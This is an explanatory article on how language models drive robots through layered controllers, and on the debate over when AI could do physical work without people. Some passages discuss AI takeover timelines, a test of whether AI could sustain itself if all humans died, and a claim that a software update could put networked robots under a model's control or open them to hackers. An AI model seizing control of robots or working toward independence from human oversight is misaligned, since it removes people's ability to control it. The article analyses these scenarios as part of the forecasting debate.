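# Robots as the link between AI and the physical world: what deployment at scale requires

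## How a robot turns an instruction into movement

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, computes a response and moves. Actuators turn control signals into force or movement. Most are electric motors, though some heavy machines use hydraulic cylinders. Sensors measure where the robot's own parts are and what is around them, and computers use those measurements to set the control signals. A robot also has a frame, a power supply and some kind of tool, such as a gripper. Factories have used robots since the early 1960s, mostly to repeat movements that engineers programmed in advance.

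A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and software agents, takes in text and images and puts out text. That text changes nothing in the physical world until a person acts on it or a machine carries it out. Over the past few years, engineers have begun to connect these models to robots, so that a sentence in ordinary English can set off a movement that nobody specifically programmed. How much good or harm AI could do outside computers depends heavily on how well this connection works, how many robots there are and who controls them.

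### From a sentence to a motor current

One task in *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) was "put the plate on the stove". Language models controlled a simulated Franka Panda, a robot arm with seven joints on a fixed base, in a kitchen scene. Franka makes the real arm and publishes how its controls work, so we can trace the instruction through to the arm's movement.

The top layer, orchestration, is a language model with tools that breaks a goal into steps, calls the robot's skills and checks the results. The model uses the instruction and a camera image to produce a plan, which here is to find the plate, grasp it, carry it across and let go above the stove. The developer documentation for Google's *Gemini Robotics ER*, a model built for this job, gives a similar example, in which "put the apple in the bowl" becomes a series of locate, grasp and place steps. To locate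 an object, the model returns a label and two coordinates between 0 and 1000, which mark a point in the image. Another program must then convert that point into a position in metres, using a distance reading and the camera's known placement.

Each step goes to a skill, which is either a hand-written routine or a policy. A policy is a program, usually a trained neural network, that maps what a robot senses to what it does next. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot motions. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) describes the usual arrangement as one loop inside another. In the outer loop, the upper model uses the overall task and the latest observations to pick an instruction in words. In the inner loop, the policy turns that instruction and each new observation into actions until a stop condition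 holds. The upper model then picks again. For the plate, the policy might follow "grasp the plate by its rim" for ten seconds before the upper model replaces it with "place it on the stove".

The policy normally outputs a target for the hand. In the plate task, this target is seven numbers, usually three for a shift in position, three for a rotation and one for the gripper. A typical command would move the hand 2 cm forward and 3 cm down, keep its angle and leave the gripper open.

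A hand target does not yet tell any motor what to do. That conversion falls to the low-level controller, the fast program that compares a joint's measured state with its target and corrects the difference. San José Pro, Hausdörfer and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, a set of open-source controllers from the Technical University of Munich, treat the gap between hand and target as a stretched spring with a damper beside it. The spring pulls harder the wider the gap, and the damper resists speed:

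F = Kp · e − Kd · v

Here e is the gap, v is the hand's speed, and Kp and Kd are the chosen stiffness and damping. The controller then multiplies this force by the transpose of the Jacobian, a matrix that relates small joint movements to the movement of the hand. The result is one torque, or turning force, for each of the seven joints.

The last step is to convert the torque command into electric current, since a motor's torque is nearly proportional to the current through its windings. Drive electronics inside the robot switch the power supply on and off very fast and adjust the share of time it stays on until the right current flows. The motors then turn the joints, and the hand moves towards the plate.

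Information then travels back up. The controller receives fresh joint angles within about a thousandth of a second. The policy receives new images and gripper forces somewhat later, and the orchestration model receives a picture of the scene and a message on how the step ended later still. If the plate slips, the controller detects only a drop in load. The policy closes the gripper again if its training covered such cases. If the policy doesn't do this, the orchestration model can compare the picture with the plan and call the grasping skill a second time.

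### What the sensors measure

A camera measures the colour and brightness of light arriving from each direction but not distance, so robots often carry depth sensors too. A depth camera measures distance by comparing two views or projecting an infrared pattern, while a lidar times the return of laser pulses. Encoders measure the angle of each joint, and the change between two readings gives its speed. Force and torque sensors measure how far a part bends or twists under load. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes the American company's humanoid control system, in which fingertip sensors register forces as small as three grams and palm cameras cover objects that the hand hides from the head cameras. An inertial measurement unit contains gyroscopes, which measure how fast the body rotates, and accelerometers, which measure acceleration together with the pull of gravity and so indicate which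 way is down. The Panda arm does not need one because its base never tilts.

Control programs need these readings in the form of a state estimate, which is a current list of joint angles and speeds, the position of the hand, the positions of nearby objects and, for a mobile robot, the location and tilt of its body. Some entries come almost directly from a sensor, while others have to be calculated. For example, the controller can calculate the hand's position from the seven joint angles and the known lengths of the arm's segments, using only geometry. Franka Emika's fact sheet for the arm lists joint torques and an estimated external torque. Controllers usually obtain such an estimate by subtracting the torque due to the arm's own weight and motion and attributing the rest to something outside the arm, such as the weight of the plate or a person's elbow.

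When two sensors measure the same thing, a robot usually averages their readings, giving more weight to the more precise one. For example, a camera-based estimate might put the plate 50 cm away with a typical error of 2 cm, while a depth sensor puts it at 48 cm with a typical error of 1 cm. Weighting the readings in inverse proportion to their squared errors, 1 to 4, gives 48.4 cm. If the errors are independent, this estimate has a typical error of 0.9 cm, smaller than either sensor's. A Kalman filter, the standard tool, repeats the weighting over time. It predicts the next state from the last one and the commanded motion, then shifts the prediction towards the new readings. Walking and flying robots depend on this because their fastest sensor, the gyroscope, drifts. A constant error of a tenth of a degree per second adds up to six degrees after a minute unless gravity readings or camera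 landmarks correct the estimate.

### The feedback loop

The standard feedback formula for one joint, known as PID control, has three terms:

τ = Kp · e + Ki · ∫e dt + Kd · de/dt

Here τ is the torque and e is the error, the target angle minus the measured angle. The proportional term applies torque in proportion to the current error. The integral term adds up past error, so it keeps growing while any error remains. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing and in practice acts as a brake.

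Real settings make this concrete. Gabl, in *Improve Joint Impedance Example*, a change to demonstration code for the Franka arm, set the first joint's stiffness Kp to 600 and its damping Kd to 50, with no integral term. Let the target be 0.500 radians and the encoder reading 0.480, an error of 0.020 radians or a little over one degree. Let the joint already be turning towards the target at 0.1 radians per second, so that the error is shrinking at that rate. Then

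τ = 600 × 0.020 − 50 × 0.1 = 12 − 5 = 7 newton metres.

The calculation runs again a thousandth of a second later. If the arm's inertia about that joint is 1 kg·m², the joint has sped up slightly to 0.107 radians per second, the error has fallen to 0.0199 radians, and the new torque is about 6.6 newton-metres. After a fifth of a second of these corrections, the error is less than 0.001 radians, and the joint has not swung past its target.

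Friction can stop the joint short of its target. If friction can hold the joint against 3 newton metres, the joint stops when the spring term has fallen to that level, at an error of 3/600 = 0.005 radians. At the end of an arm reaching 70 cm, that is 3.5 mm. San José Pro and colleagues measured similar errors, between 0.8 and 5.5 mm depending on the settings, on a real Franka arm with no integral term. An integral term removes these errors by raising the torque until the joint moves. But if the hand is pressing on the stove and cannot advance, the integral term keeps growing and the arm pushes harder. Controllers for contact tasks therefore often leave the term out and add a calculated torque to offset gravity and sometimes friction.

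After calculating each torque from the formula, the program limits it. On the Franka arm used for the experiments in *Tune to Learn* (Bronars, Park and Agrawal, 2026), the program caps each torque at a permitted maximum and lets it change by at most 990 newton metres per second, or just under 1 newton metre per cycle. With the gains above, a 0.02-radian jump in the target immediately raises the calculated torque by 12 newton metres, and the rate limit spreads that rise over about 12 milliseconds.

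A loop like this has to be deterministic, meaning that it must give the same output for the same input and state within a guaranteed time. Franka's *Minimum system and network requirements* requires the network round trip, the user's calculation and the robot's own processing to take less than 1 millisecond in total. The arm discards any torque command that arrives late and reuses the last good one, and it stops after 20 misses in a row. A language model that needs two seconds for a reply would miss 2,000 deadlines. Determinism doesn't prevent errors in the target, and the controller drives a joint to a mistaken target just as precisely as to a correct one.

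### Why the layers run at different speeds

A robot arm can keep moving while a large model computes its next output. A hand moving at 30 cm per second travels 10 cm between outputs from a policy that produces three a second, but only 0.3 mm between cycles of a controller running at 1,000 cycles a second. Hochedel and Lalonde (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured roughly three outputs a second for OpenVLA, an openly available VLA, when they sent camera images from a robot arm in Montreal to a server and the model's commands back. *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* (2019) points out that a policy can be this slow because the controller underneath keeps following the last target until another arrives.

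A robot that plans and moves in turn can spend most of its time waiting. In *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026), a real two-armed robot took longer to generate each plan than to carry it out, and its arms were idle for 71% of the running time. Designers avoid this by running the slow planner and the fast motion policy at the same time. The first version of Figure's *Helix* called them "System 2" and "System 1". According to *Leap-VLA* (2026), Helix's language-and-vision model has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and runs 7 to 9 times a second, while its motion policy has 80 million and runs 200 times a second. The motion policy therefore works from information up to a seventh of a second old, and *Leap-VLA* deals with this by feeding the measured age of that information into the motion network.

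| Layer | What it passes down | Typical cycles per second | Source for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning or orchestration model | The next instruction or goal | Under 1 to about 9 | Berman and colleagues; *Leap-VLA* |
| Policy | Targets for the hand or joints | 3 to 200 | Hochedel and Lalonde; Figure |
| Hand-position controller | Commands for each joint | 500 to 3,000 | Bahls and colleagues |
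| Joint controller | Commands for each motor | 500 to 10,000 | Bahls and colleagues |
| Motor drive | Switching signals that set the current | 20,000 to 100,000 | Bahls and colleagues |

The three bottom rows come from *Robotic Demands on On-Board Data Processing* (Bahls, Bihler and colleagues, German Aerospace Center, 2019), which also explains why regular timing matters as much as speed. Engineers design these loops with mathematics that treats time as continuous, but a computer samples the robot in steps, so the mathematics holds only if the steps are short and evenly spaced. When it holds, the proportional and derivative terms, plus an allowance for gravity, bring an arm to rest at its target, according to a proof by Takegaki and Arimoto cited by Bronars and colleagues. Engineers keep the fast layers simple to get this kind of guarantee, and because a short formula takes a known time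 to run, which a program with many branches may not.

Figure has partly moved away from this. The fastest layer of Helix 02, which handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second, is itself a neural network with 10 million parameters. According to Figure, it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. A network of fixed size can also meet a deadline reliably, but the classical proof does not apply to it, so confidence in its behaviour has to rest on testing.

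The layers of a robot's control system can each work separately but fail when combined. Hochedel and Lalonde found that models which looked promising on recorded data moved the real arm unstably, and they traced much of the trouble to mismatches in timing, image preparation and coordinate frames. For example, "two centimetres along x" is a different direction when measured from the robot's base than when measured from a tilted hand. The controller's stiffness also affects how well the layers above it perform. In simulated block stacking, Bronars and colleagues trained policies by imitation with many different controller settings. Policies succeeded in 85% of attempts with soft, heavily damped settings and in 39% with the rest.

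### What the orchestration layer can and cannot change

*Tools for your to do list with Spot and Gemini Robotics* describes how two Boston Dynamics engineers used a Google model to make Spot, the company's four-legged robot, tidy a living room. They gave the model a few tools for going to a location, taking a picture, identifying an object, grasping it and putting it down. The model chose which tool to call, in what order and on which object, and it adjusted when a tool returned a message such as "I can't pick up something while my hand is full." It could not change how Spot walks, navigates or closes its gripper, because Spot's own software controls those actions and the interface offers no command to change them.

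The orchestration layer can change goals, order, objects and places, and it can retry or give up. It cannot shorten the control cycle, rewrite the feedback formula or exceed a torque limit unless an interface allows it. The builder of each system chooses where that boundary lies, and some interfaces allow a good deal. The documentation for the Munich controllers, learnsyslab's *Getting started controller details*, describes a channel for changing the arm's stiffness while it moves, within a minimum and maximum that the user sets beforehand. Franka Robotics' *Franka Control Interface Overview* lists direct torque commands among its control modes. Berman and colleagues tested language models at every level from motor torques to a ready-made policy.

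A model restricted to picking up and putting down objects can still cause harm. It can place a plastic plate on a hot burner, and every layer below it will execute the command smoothly. Safety functions such as emergency stops are designed to work whatever the model commands. Checking the outcome is also hard. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that Google's newest orchestration model assigned video frames to the correct one of five stages of task progress 57.4% of the time. Guessing would be right 20% of the time if the stages were equally common.

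Some recent systems replace the trained policy with a robot-use agent, a general language model that operates a robot as one of its tools without being trained for that robot. *RoboMATCH* (2026) argues that a fixed division of timing does not work when such a model outputs the actions itself, and that the length of each command has to vary with the stage of the task. For example, a hand crossing an empty counter can follow one command for a second or two, but in the last centimetre above the stove the robot has to check its surroundings much sooner.

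### Kinds of robot

A robot's behaviour when commands stop distinguishes the main kinds better than shape does. A fixed industrial arm holds its position or locks its brakes. Because its base never moves, it needs no balance and can position its hand precisely, but it works only within reach. A wheeled robot rolls to a halt and stays upright. It works well on flat floors and poorly on stairs. Cars, lorries and tractors have few things to control, chiefly steering, drive and brakes, but their mass and speed make delays dangerous. At 100 km/h, a car travels 28 metres in a second. A four-rotor drone stays up only while its flight controller uses inertial readings to adjust the rotor speeds many times a second. Higher-level software can send the controller waypoints much less often.

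Legged robots have to balance as well as move. Berman and colleagues used two from the Chinese maker Unitree, the four-legged Go2, which has 12 powered joints, and the humanoid G1, which has 29. Small errors topple these robots unless corrected at once, and the humanoid collapses if its motor commands are set to zero. But legs can reach places that wheels cannot, and a humanoid also fits workplaces laid out for people. Digit, a humanoid from Agility Robotics, carries 25-pound baskets from a press to a conveyor belt in a car-parts factory in South Carolina. *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors* describes how engineers map the site and set the pick-up point, the drop-off point and the type of object, while the robot's own control software handles the joints. The orchestration layer can therefore direct a humanoid much as it would a wheeled cart with a gripper.

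People who agree on how this machinery works still disagree about what follows from it. Some think physical work will limit AI for a long time, because skill with language does little to help a robot handle contact, keep its balance or work reliably. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Communications of the ACM, before the current models appeared, that language has nothing to do with the hard problems of robotics. Others think sufficiently capable AI will soon have all the robots it needs, because it would speed up both the development of robot software and the factories that build robots. Still others see a nearer danger in existing robots that are already connected to a network. Isola (2026) argues in *Robot-Use Agents* that a software update that sends a robot's sensor data to a language model and returns motor commands could be enough to put the robot under the model's control, and that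 hackers could exploit the same channel.

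## The view that physical work will remain the bottleneck

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has reported on self-driving cars and delivery robots for years, thinks AI could become extremely intelligent and still depend on people for physical work for decades. In *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* (2023), an essay in his newsletter Understanding AI, he found it plausible that AI systems would learn to improve their own code and perhaps surpass people at mental work. But he asked what such a system could do without workers, infrastructure or raw materials. The physicist Leo Szilard saw in 1939 that an atomic bomb was possible, but building one took six years, billions of dollars and tens of thousands of people. Lee concluded that an AI takeover, if one came, would be gradual and last decades. An AI that outdid every mathematician and programmer would not refute his argument,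 which rests on AI's dependence on people for physical work.

He put dates on this view in June 2026, when the magazine Asterisk published a debate between him and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, discussed when AI systems and their machines could maintain and expand themselves with no human labour, which Cotra calls self-sufficient AI. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee's median is 50 years. He gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and a 10 to 20% chance of never happening. His case rests on six premises:

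- Robot hands lack the touch and dexterity of human hands.
- Robots wear out quickly and cost a lot to repair.
- Going from a working prototype to mass use takes 10 to 20 years.
- For most tasks, a specialised machine paired with a person is cheaper than a general-purpose robot.
- The last 1% of a job still needs a person on the spot.
- Much industrial knowledge exists only in workers' heads.

Mass production accounts for only 10 to 20 years of the forecast's median of 50. Most of the remaining 30 to 40 years would presumably be spent building a robot good enough to mass-produce.

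### Hands and touch

Lee says dancing is fairly easy for robots, while picking something up without crushing it is hard because it takes exactly the right force. He says some of this probably comes from Rodney Brooks. In September 2025, Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that humanoid companies were collecting the wrong data. Figure and Tesla had both announced plans to train robots on video of people using their hands.

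Brooks accepts that neural networks trained on huge datasets transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language, but he says engineers already had good ways to capture the signal in each case. Speech systems start with methods that telephone engineers developed by working out which parts of a sound a listener needs. Image systems use cameras and a network structure modelled on the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Writing is itself a way of recording language. Nobody has developed an equivalent technology for recording, storing, sending and replaying touch.

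Human touch involves a lot of signals to record. The hairless skin of a hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, roughly 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger, and other sensors register stretch and tension in the muscles. In a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. When her fingertips are anaesthetised, she can still feel the rest of her hand, but she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long. The video shows how much a person who learned a task with touch relies on it. She still lit the match without feeling in her fingertips, though, and a machine that learned the task some other way might not need touch.

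Clara Collier, who moderated the Asterisk debate, raised the usual reply that a robot hand might combine a crude pressure sensor with infrared and other signals. Self-driving cars similarly use lidar and radar to make up for some of the ways their cameras fall short of the human eye. Brooks does not reject this. When a reader of his essay suggested something similar, he answered that he was arguing only against training on ordinary colour cameras alone. That is a much narrower claim than his title suggests. Figure's newer hands already have force sensors in the fingertips.

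Recent results cast doubt on even the narrower claim. Brooks had pointed to fifteen everyday tasks, such as using a key and spreading peanut butter, that Benjie Holson, a colleague at his company Robust.AI, proposed as a test for humanoids. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* (2026), the company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months, using robots without force sensors. A wrist camera films the rubber fingers and the object as they deform, and the policy infers the force from the images. Holson had expected several of these tasks to need force sensors. He used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six.

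Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports an average success rate of 52%, after less than nine hours of data collection for most tasks. Two of the hardest tasks were physically impossible for the robot, because its gripper was too wide for a shirt sleeve and it could not peel an orange without a metal tool. Holson warns that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make it fail, and in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* he compares today's robots to a three-year-old with a computer's patience. Robots can evidently learn more from cameras than Brooks allowed. But a robot that fails half the time is still not much use in a factory, and a test done by sight doesn't show whether a robot can find an object by feel at the bottom of a bag, which Brooks says many manufacturing workers have to do.

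Remote control can show whether a robot is limited by its body or its software. If a person can do a job through the robot's body, the body is good enough for that job. A later article in Understanding AI, Lee's own newsletter, notes that people were apparently controlling Tesla's Optimus robots when the robots tended bar in 2024. So the limit there was software, which counts against Lee's emphasis on bodies, at least for undemanding jobs.

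How long the gap lasts may depend on data. The funder Coefficient Giving cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that the largest manipulation models use only about 1% of the computing power that leading models in other fields use. Data, rather than computing power, seems to be the constraint, and Coefficient Giving thinks it could ease quickly as more robots go to work. By contrast, Brooks (2026) predicted in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that the dexterity of deployed robots "will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", though he added that it might improve markedly and still be pathetic by comparison. He has a commercial interest, since his company, Robust.AI, sells wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why he bothers when humanoids are coming. But he has also sold thousands of robots with arms to factories, so he is better placed than most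 to judge which robots last there.

### Wear, repair and mass production

Lee contrasts the human body, which can work for decades and heals its own cuts, with a prototype robot that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. He argues that nobody will find a robot worth using if its elbow motor grinds down every week. He thinks the fall in manufacturing costs is predictable once production has started, but progress in reliability is not.

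Hands are a weak point here too. Brooks says nobody has yet made jointed fingers with the strength, robustness and lifetime that industry needs, so most robot hands still have two parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s. Simpler machines last well. A Sawyer, an upper-body robot from his former company Rethink Robotics, had run for 35,236 hours when it shut down in an Oregon factory in late 2025, equivalent to four years of nonstop operation. Durability seems to be more of a problem for fingers and legs than for robots in general.

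Legs also make robots dangerous. A walking humanoid keeps its balance by driving its motors hard, and if it falls, its legs can strike a bystander with great force. A robot scaled up to twice the height has eight times the mass, so its motors must supply at least eight times the energy. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot. He doesn't expect such robots to be approved to share space with people, including those they are supposed to help, until someone designs a safer kind.

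Once a prototype has everything it needs, Lee allows 10 to 20 years to reach between 100 million and a billion robots. Brooks is more pessimistic in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. He says software typically takes 20 years or more to spread, hardware takes longer, and technologies that reshaped the world economy did so only after more than 50 years of large-scale use. In 1987, Brooks saw a talk about a car driving itself on a German motorway. By August 2026, 39 years later, Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, had a licence for about 4,000 cars in San Francisco.

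The total number of launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew by 38% a year for eight years, which Brooks calls very fast for any complex technology. At that rate, 10,000 robots would become 100 million in about 29 years. If the number doubled every year, a case Cotra put to Lee, it would take about 13. By this rough measure, Lee's 10 to 20 years already assumes unusually fast growth. But all of these precedents come from economies in which people did the engineering and the building. Much of the disagreement between Lee and Cotra is about whether the precedents still apply when AI does much of that work.

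### Starship's sidewalk robots

Lee's favourite example is Starship, a delivery company he misjudged himself. Starship, which is unconnected with SpaceX's rocket of that name, runs six-wheeled robots that carry takeaway food along pavements at about 6 km/h. In Ars Technica's *The pandemic is bringing us closer to our robot takeout future* (2020), Lee wrote that human food delivery could seem an anachronism "in a decade or two". He tried the service at George Mason University in Virginia for Full Stack Economics' *I ordered robot takeout on two campuses with wildly different results* (2022), and a robot brought him a doughnut in about ten minutes. Starship then had 2,000 robots, up from 700 two years earlier, and Lee believed an executive who told him the cost per delivery was low enough for the company to expand as fast as it could.

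By 2026 Starship was far bigger, but its robots were still not everywhere. Lee says he can't tell exactly why, since the hardware needed no breakthrough. He suspects thin profits, maintenance work and the slow process of making robots reliable and easy to repair. According to his 2022 report, expanding to each new campus took time because Starship had to get permission from local authorities, map the pavements, hire staff and sign up restaurants. Students plugged the robots in at night and wiped them down. Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, counts at least three people in every robot food delivery: one who loads the food, the customer who takes it out, and a remote operator who can take over.

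The example shows that a robot can work well and still spread slowly. It is weaker evidence about self-sufficient AI, because delivering a sandwich earns little and nobody had much reason to spend heavily on removing the last human helpers. Collier pointed out that the rewards for automating a chip factory would be far larger. Also, Lee's 2020 forecast cannot fail before 2030.

### The last 1% of a job

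Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job with specialised machines, hire people for the rest, and then scale up. A robot bolted to the floor is cheaper, tougher and easier to repair than a humanoid, and it only needs someone to bring it boxes of parts. The humanoid Digit already does this kind of carrying in a South Carolina car-parts factory, so the division of labour between people and machines is less settled than Lee implies.

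The remaining 1% can take far more than 1% of the workers. Suppose each robot needs help for 1% of an eight-hour shift, or about five minutes. One person could look after a hundred robots in a single building, but not if they were at sites an hour's drive apart. Lee's examples are similarly dispersed: replacing cable on telephone poles, connecting fibre in crawl spaces, and keeping a particular mine in Chile running. It is also hard to predict when the remaining 1% will shrink. Lee says Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and forecasts of when it would reach 99.99% proved unreliable.

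Waymo's cars still create work for people. Brooks describes an app that pays gig workers around $20 for small fixes that a taxi driver would do, such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Requests for remote help can also arrive all at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals, but in some cases their software first requested confirmation from a remote worker. So many requests came in together that answers were delayed, and stationary cars blocked junctions. Remote staff can serve a whole city, but a person or another robot has to go to the car to close a door.

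### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know, for example, which settings prevent a particular fault in a particular machine. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down. An AI that inherited the factories might face the same problem.

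Cotra replied that automating those workers' jobs would be profitable, so companies would already have trained AI systems on the tacit knowledge through reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for succeeding at a task. Cotra also argued that a sufficiently capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee was unsure that automating the jobs would be profitable. He said factories have probably automated most routine tasks already, and the people who remain are there to fix machines when something goes wrong. But he said he doesn't know the industry well enough to hold a strong view.

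Cotra's point about training seems stronger for chip factories than for their suppliers. An AI can learn from factory workers while they are still on the job, which greatly weakens Lee's thought experiment. But Collier noted that there is less incentive to automate the production of thousands of upstream parts and materials, and for those Cotra relies on general-purpose robots that can learn unfamiliar work. Such robots would still have to experiment on real equipment, which takes time no matter how fast their AI runs.

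### What would change Lee's mind

Lee says he will watch how many humanoids companies make, what the robots can do and, above all, what they cost and how easily people can repair them. If these improve faster than he expects, he will bring his dates forward. A rapid rise in production would suggest he was wrong, even if the robots were mediocre. He told Cotra that cheap, reliable humanoids with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps if people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs. This is a large concession, because his forecast then depends more on cost and repair than on matching the human hand.

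If robotics advances quickly but companies make few humanoids, Lee will take that as a sign that people are still essential. Cotra would interpret the same evidence differently. She wants someone to map every step in producing chips and power and track how many people each step needs. If specialised machines kept reducing the number of people needed, she would count that as progress towards self-sufficient AI, though she accepts that the last steps might need humanoids or something more exotic.

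## The view that capable AI will soon have enough robots

Self-sufficient AI, the milestone in Cotra's debate with Lee, comes from a January 2026 post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. Her test is whether AI systems and the chips, power plants, factories and robots they depend on could keep copying themselves indefinitely if everyone on Earth suddenly died. Robots would then have to maintain the power grid and the buildings that house the chips. To expand, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations. Over longer periods, the AI systems would need new science to replace materials and energy sources that ran out.

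Cotra thinks AI might meet this standard within five years, and that it more likely than not will within ten. Her forecast covers what people build and deploy as well as what AI can do. If AI could run every power station but people still ran them all, it would not be self-sufficient. She expects any gap between capability and deployment to close quickly, because AI companies, chipmakers and their suppliers would rush to automate their own work.

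### Minds before bodies

Cotra's main reason is that software seems to limit robots more than hardware does. In a debate with Lee, she said she thought software had also been the bigger obstacle for self-driving cars. Factories already make humanoid robots in growing numbers, although the robots are not yet very useful. An AI that could operate them well would therefore have many robots available as soon as it arrived.

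She expects physical work to follow the same pattern as mental work. Programmers first automated arithmetic and chess with specialised methods. Later, models trained on a very broad range of material learned to code, converse and write essays at around the same time. Factory robots and self-driving cars are still fairly specialised, and she thinks general-purpose robots will take on the remaining physical work. She is less sure about hands. She would like to know whether anyone could build a great robot hand for $100 million, because the answer would help show whether the obstacle is cost or a lack of knowledge.

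Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, makes a similar argument in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. He argues that such an AI could also operate robots, since remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation already require spatial reasoning, physical prediction and learning on the job. He doesn't think robot bodies need to be very good. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Designers could also mount a tool directly on a robot arm, so the arm wouldn't need a hand to hold it.

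These examples show that a capable operator can do a lot of work with a crude manipulator. They are weaker evidence about cost, because people used remote manipulators mainly where nobody could be present and even a slow machine was useful. The argument also assumes much of its conclusion in how it defines AGI. If an AI can learn an unfamiliar job by practising it, Lee's worry about unwritten knowledge largely disappears. But Binder himself wrote in August 2026 that current systems were not close to AGI.

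### Three stages of an industrial explosion

If AI can do physical work, it can also build the machines that do more of it. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe the result in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). An industrial explosion is an accelerating growth of physical production once robots build the factories that build more robots. They expect three stages:

- **AI-directed human labour.** AI systems tell human workers what to do and how. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
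- **Fully autonomous robot factories.** Robots replace the human workers. With today's physical technology and full automation of mental work, they estimate that the factories and robots could copy themselves about once a year.
- **Nanotechnology.** Very small machines build almost any structure that physics allows, including more of themselves. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast from January 2026 with Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill, discusses the case for doubling times of a week.

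The evidence for some stages is much stronger than for others. People already follow instructions from software, and robots already help to build robots. For nanotechnology, the main evidence is that living things copy themselves quickly. One reader of *The Industrial Explosion* pointed out that fruit flies can double their biomass every one to three days. This shows that fast copying is physically possible where food is plentiful, but not that anyone could design a machine that does it. Cotra treats nanotechnology as a separate route to self-sufficient AI, which might even come before the robot route, and she finds it hard to be confident that its probability is low.

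Economists have their own reason to expect acceleration. Extra factories are of little use today without people to staff them. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue that if AI workers could be added as easily as machines, the economy could return to increasing returns to scale, where doubling every input more than doubles output. They ask whether growth could then become about ten times faster, a change comparable to the Industrial Revolution.

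### Why durability matters so much

A simple formula shows what the robot-factory stage depends on:

growth rate = (s × h ÷ c) − d

Here s is the share of robot labour that goes into making more robots, and h is the number of hours each robot works in a year. Building one new robot takes c robot-hours, including its share of the labour for mining, parts, factories and power. The scrappage rate d is the fraction of robots that wear out each year.

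Suppose half of all robot labour goes into new robots, each robot works 6,000 hours a year, a new one takes 3,000 robot-hours, and a fifth of the robots wear out annually. Then

growth rate = (0.5 × 6,000 ÷ 3,000) − 0.2 = 0.8 per year.

At that rate the number of robots doubles about every 0.87 years (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 0.8), so a million robots would become about three billion in ten years. These inputs are illustrative, since there is no robot economy yet in which to measure them.

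If the robots last only one year, the scrappage rate rises to 1 and growth stops. A robot that lasts five years spends 15,000 hours making robots, enough to build five, while one that lasts a year spends 3,000 hours, just enough to replace itself. However capable the AI is, the number of robots can't grow unless each one builds more than one new robot before it wears out.

Lee's example of an elbow motor that grinds down every week fits the same formula, except that the robot needs a repair rather than a replacement. Suppose each weekly repair uses 38 robot-hours, including those needed to make the new motor. Repairs then take up about 2,000 of the 6,000 hours, and the doubling time rises to about a year and a half. If each repair used 92 hours, growth would stop. The outcome therefore depends on both how often robots break down and how many robot-hours each repair takes. The two sides disagree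 mainly about how easily these can be improved. Lee thinks progress on reliability and repair will be slow and hard to predict, while Cotra expects much more intelligent AI to help.

Better AI could also compensate for poor durability by reducing c, the work needed to make each new robot. If c fell to 1,500 hours, even robots that lasted one year would double in number in about eight months. In the third part of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder adds that a fast-growing economy should often prefer cheap machines that wear out sooner. If output doubles every year, the economy grows more than a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine, so most of the machine's work comes when the economy is too large for it to matter much. In the robot example, halving the five-year life while cutting c from 3,000 to 2,000 hours would raise the growth rate from 0.8 to 1.1. But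 a machine made too cheaply will fail before it has done as much work as went into making it.

### The estimate from input-output tables

The formula combines mining, steelmaking, construction and power generation into one number, c. Binder estimates the detail behind that number using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. Binder uses the US government's 2017 tables, which cover 402 industries, together with companion data on the buildings and equipment each industry owns.

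The fastest possible growth comes from a balance that each product has to satisfy. With all output reinvested and no foreign trade,

x = Ax + Dx + gKx.

Here x lists each industry's yearly output. Ax is the output that industries use up as materials, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gKx is the new equipment needed to grow at rate g. A computer finds the mix of industries that allows the highest g, a problem that the mathematician John von Neumann worked out. Suppose there is only one industry, where a dollar of yearly output uses 40 cents of materials and a dollar of equipment, and a tenth of the equipment wears out each year. Then 50 cents remain for expansion, so output grows at a rate of 0.5 per year and doubles in 1.4 years.

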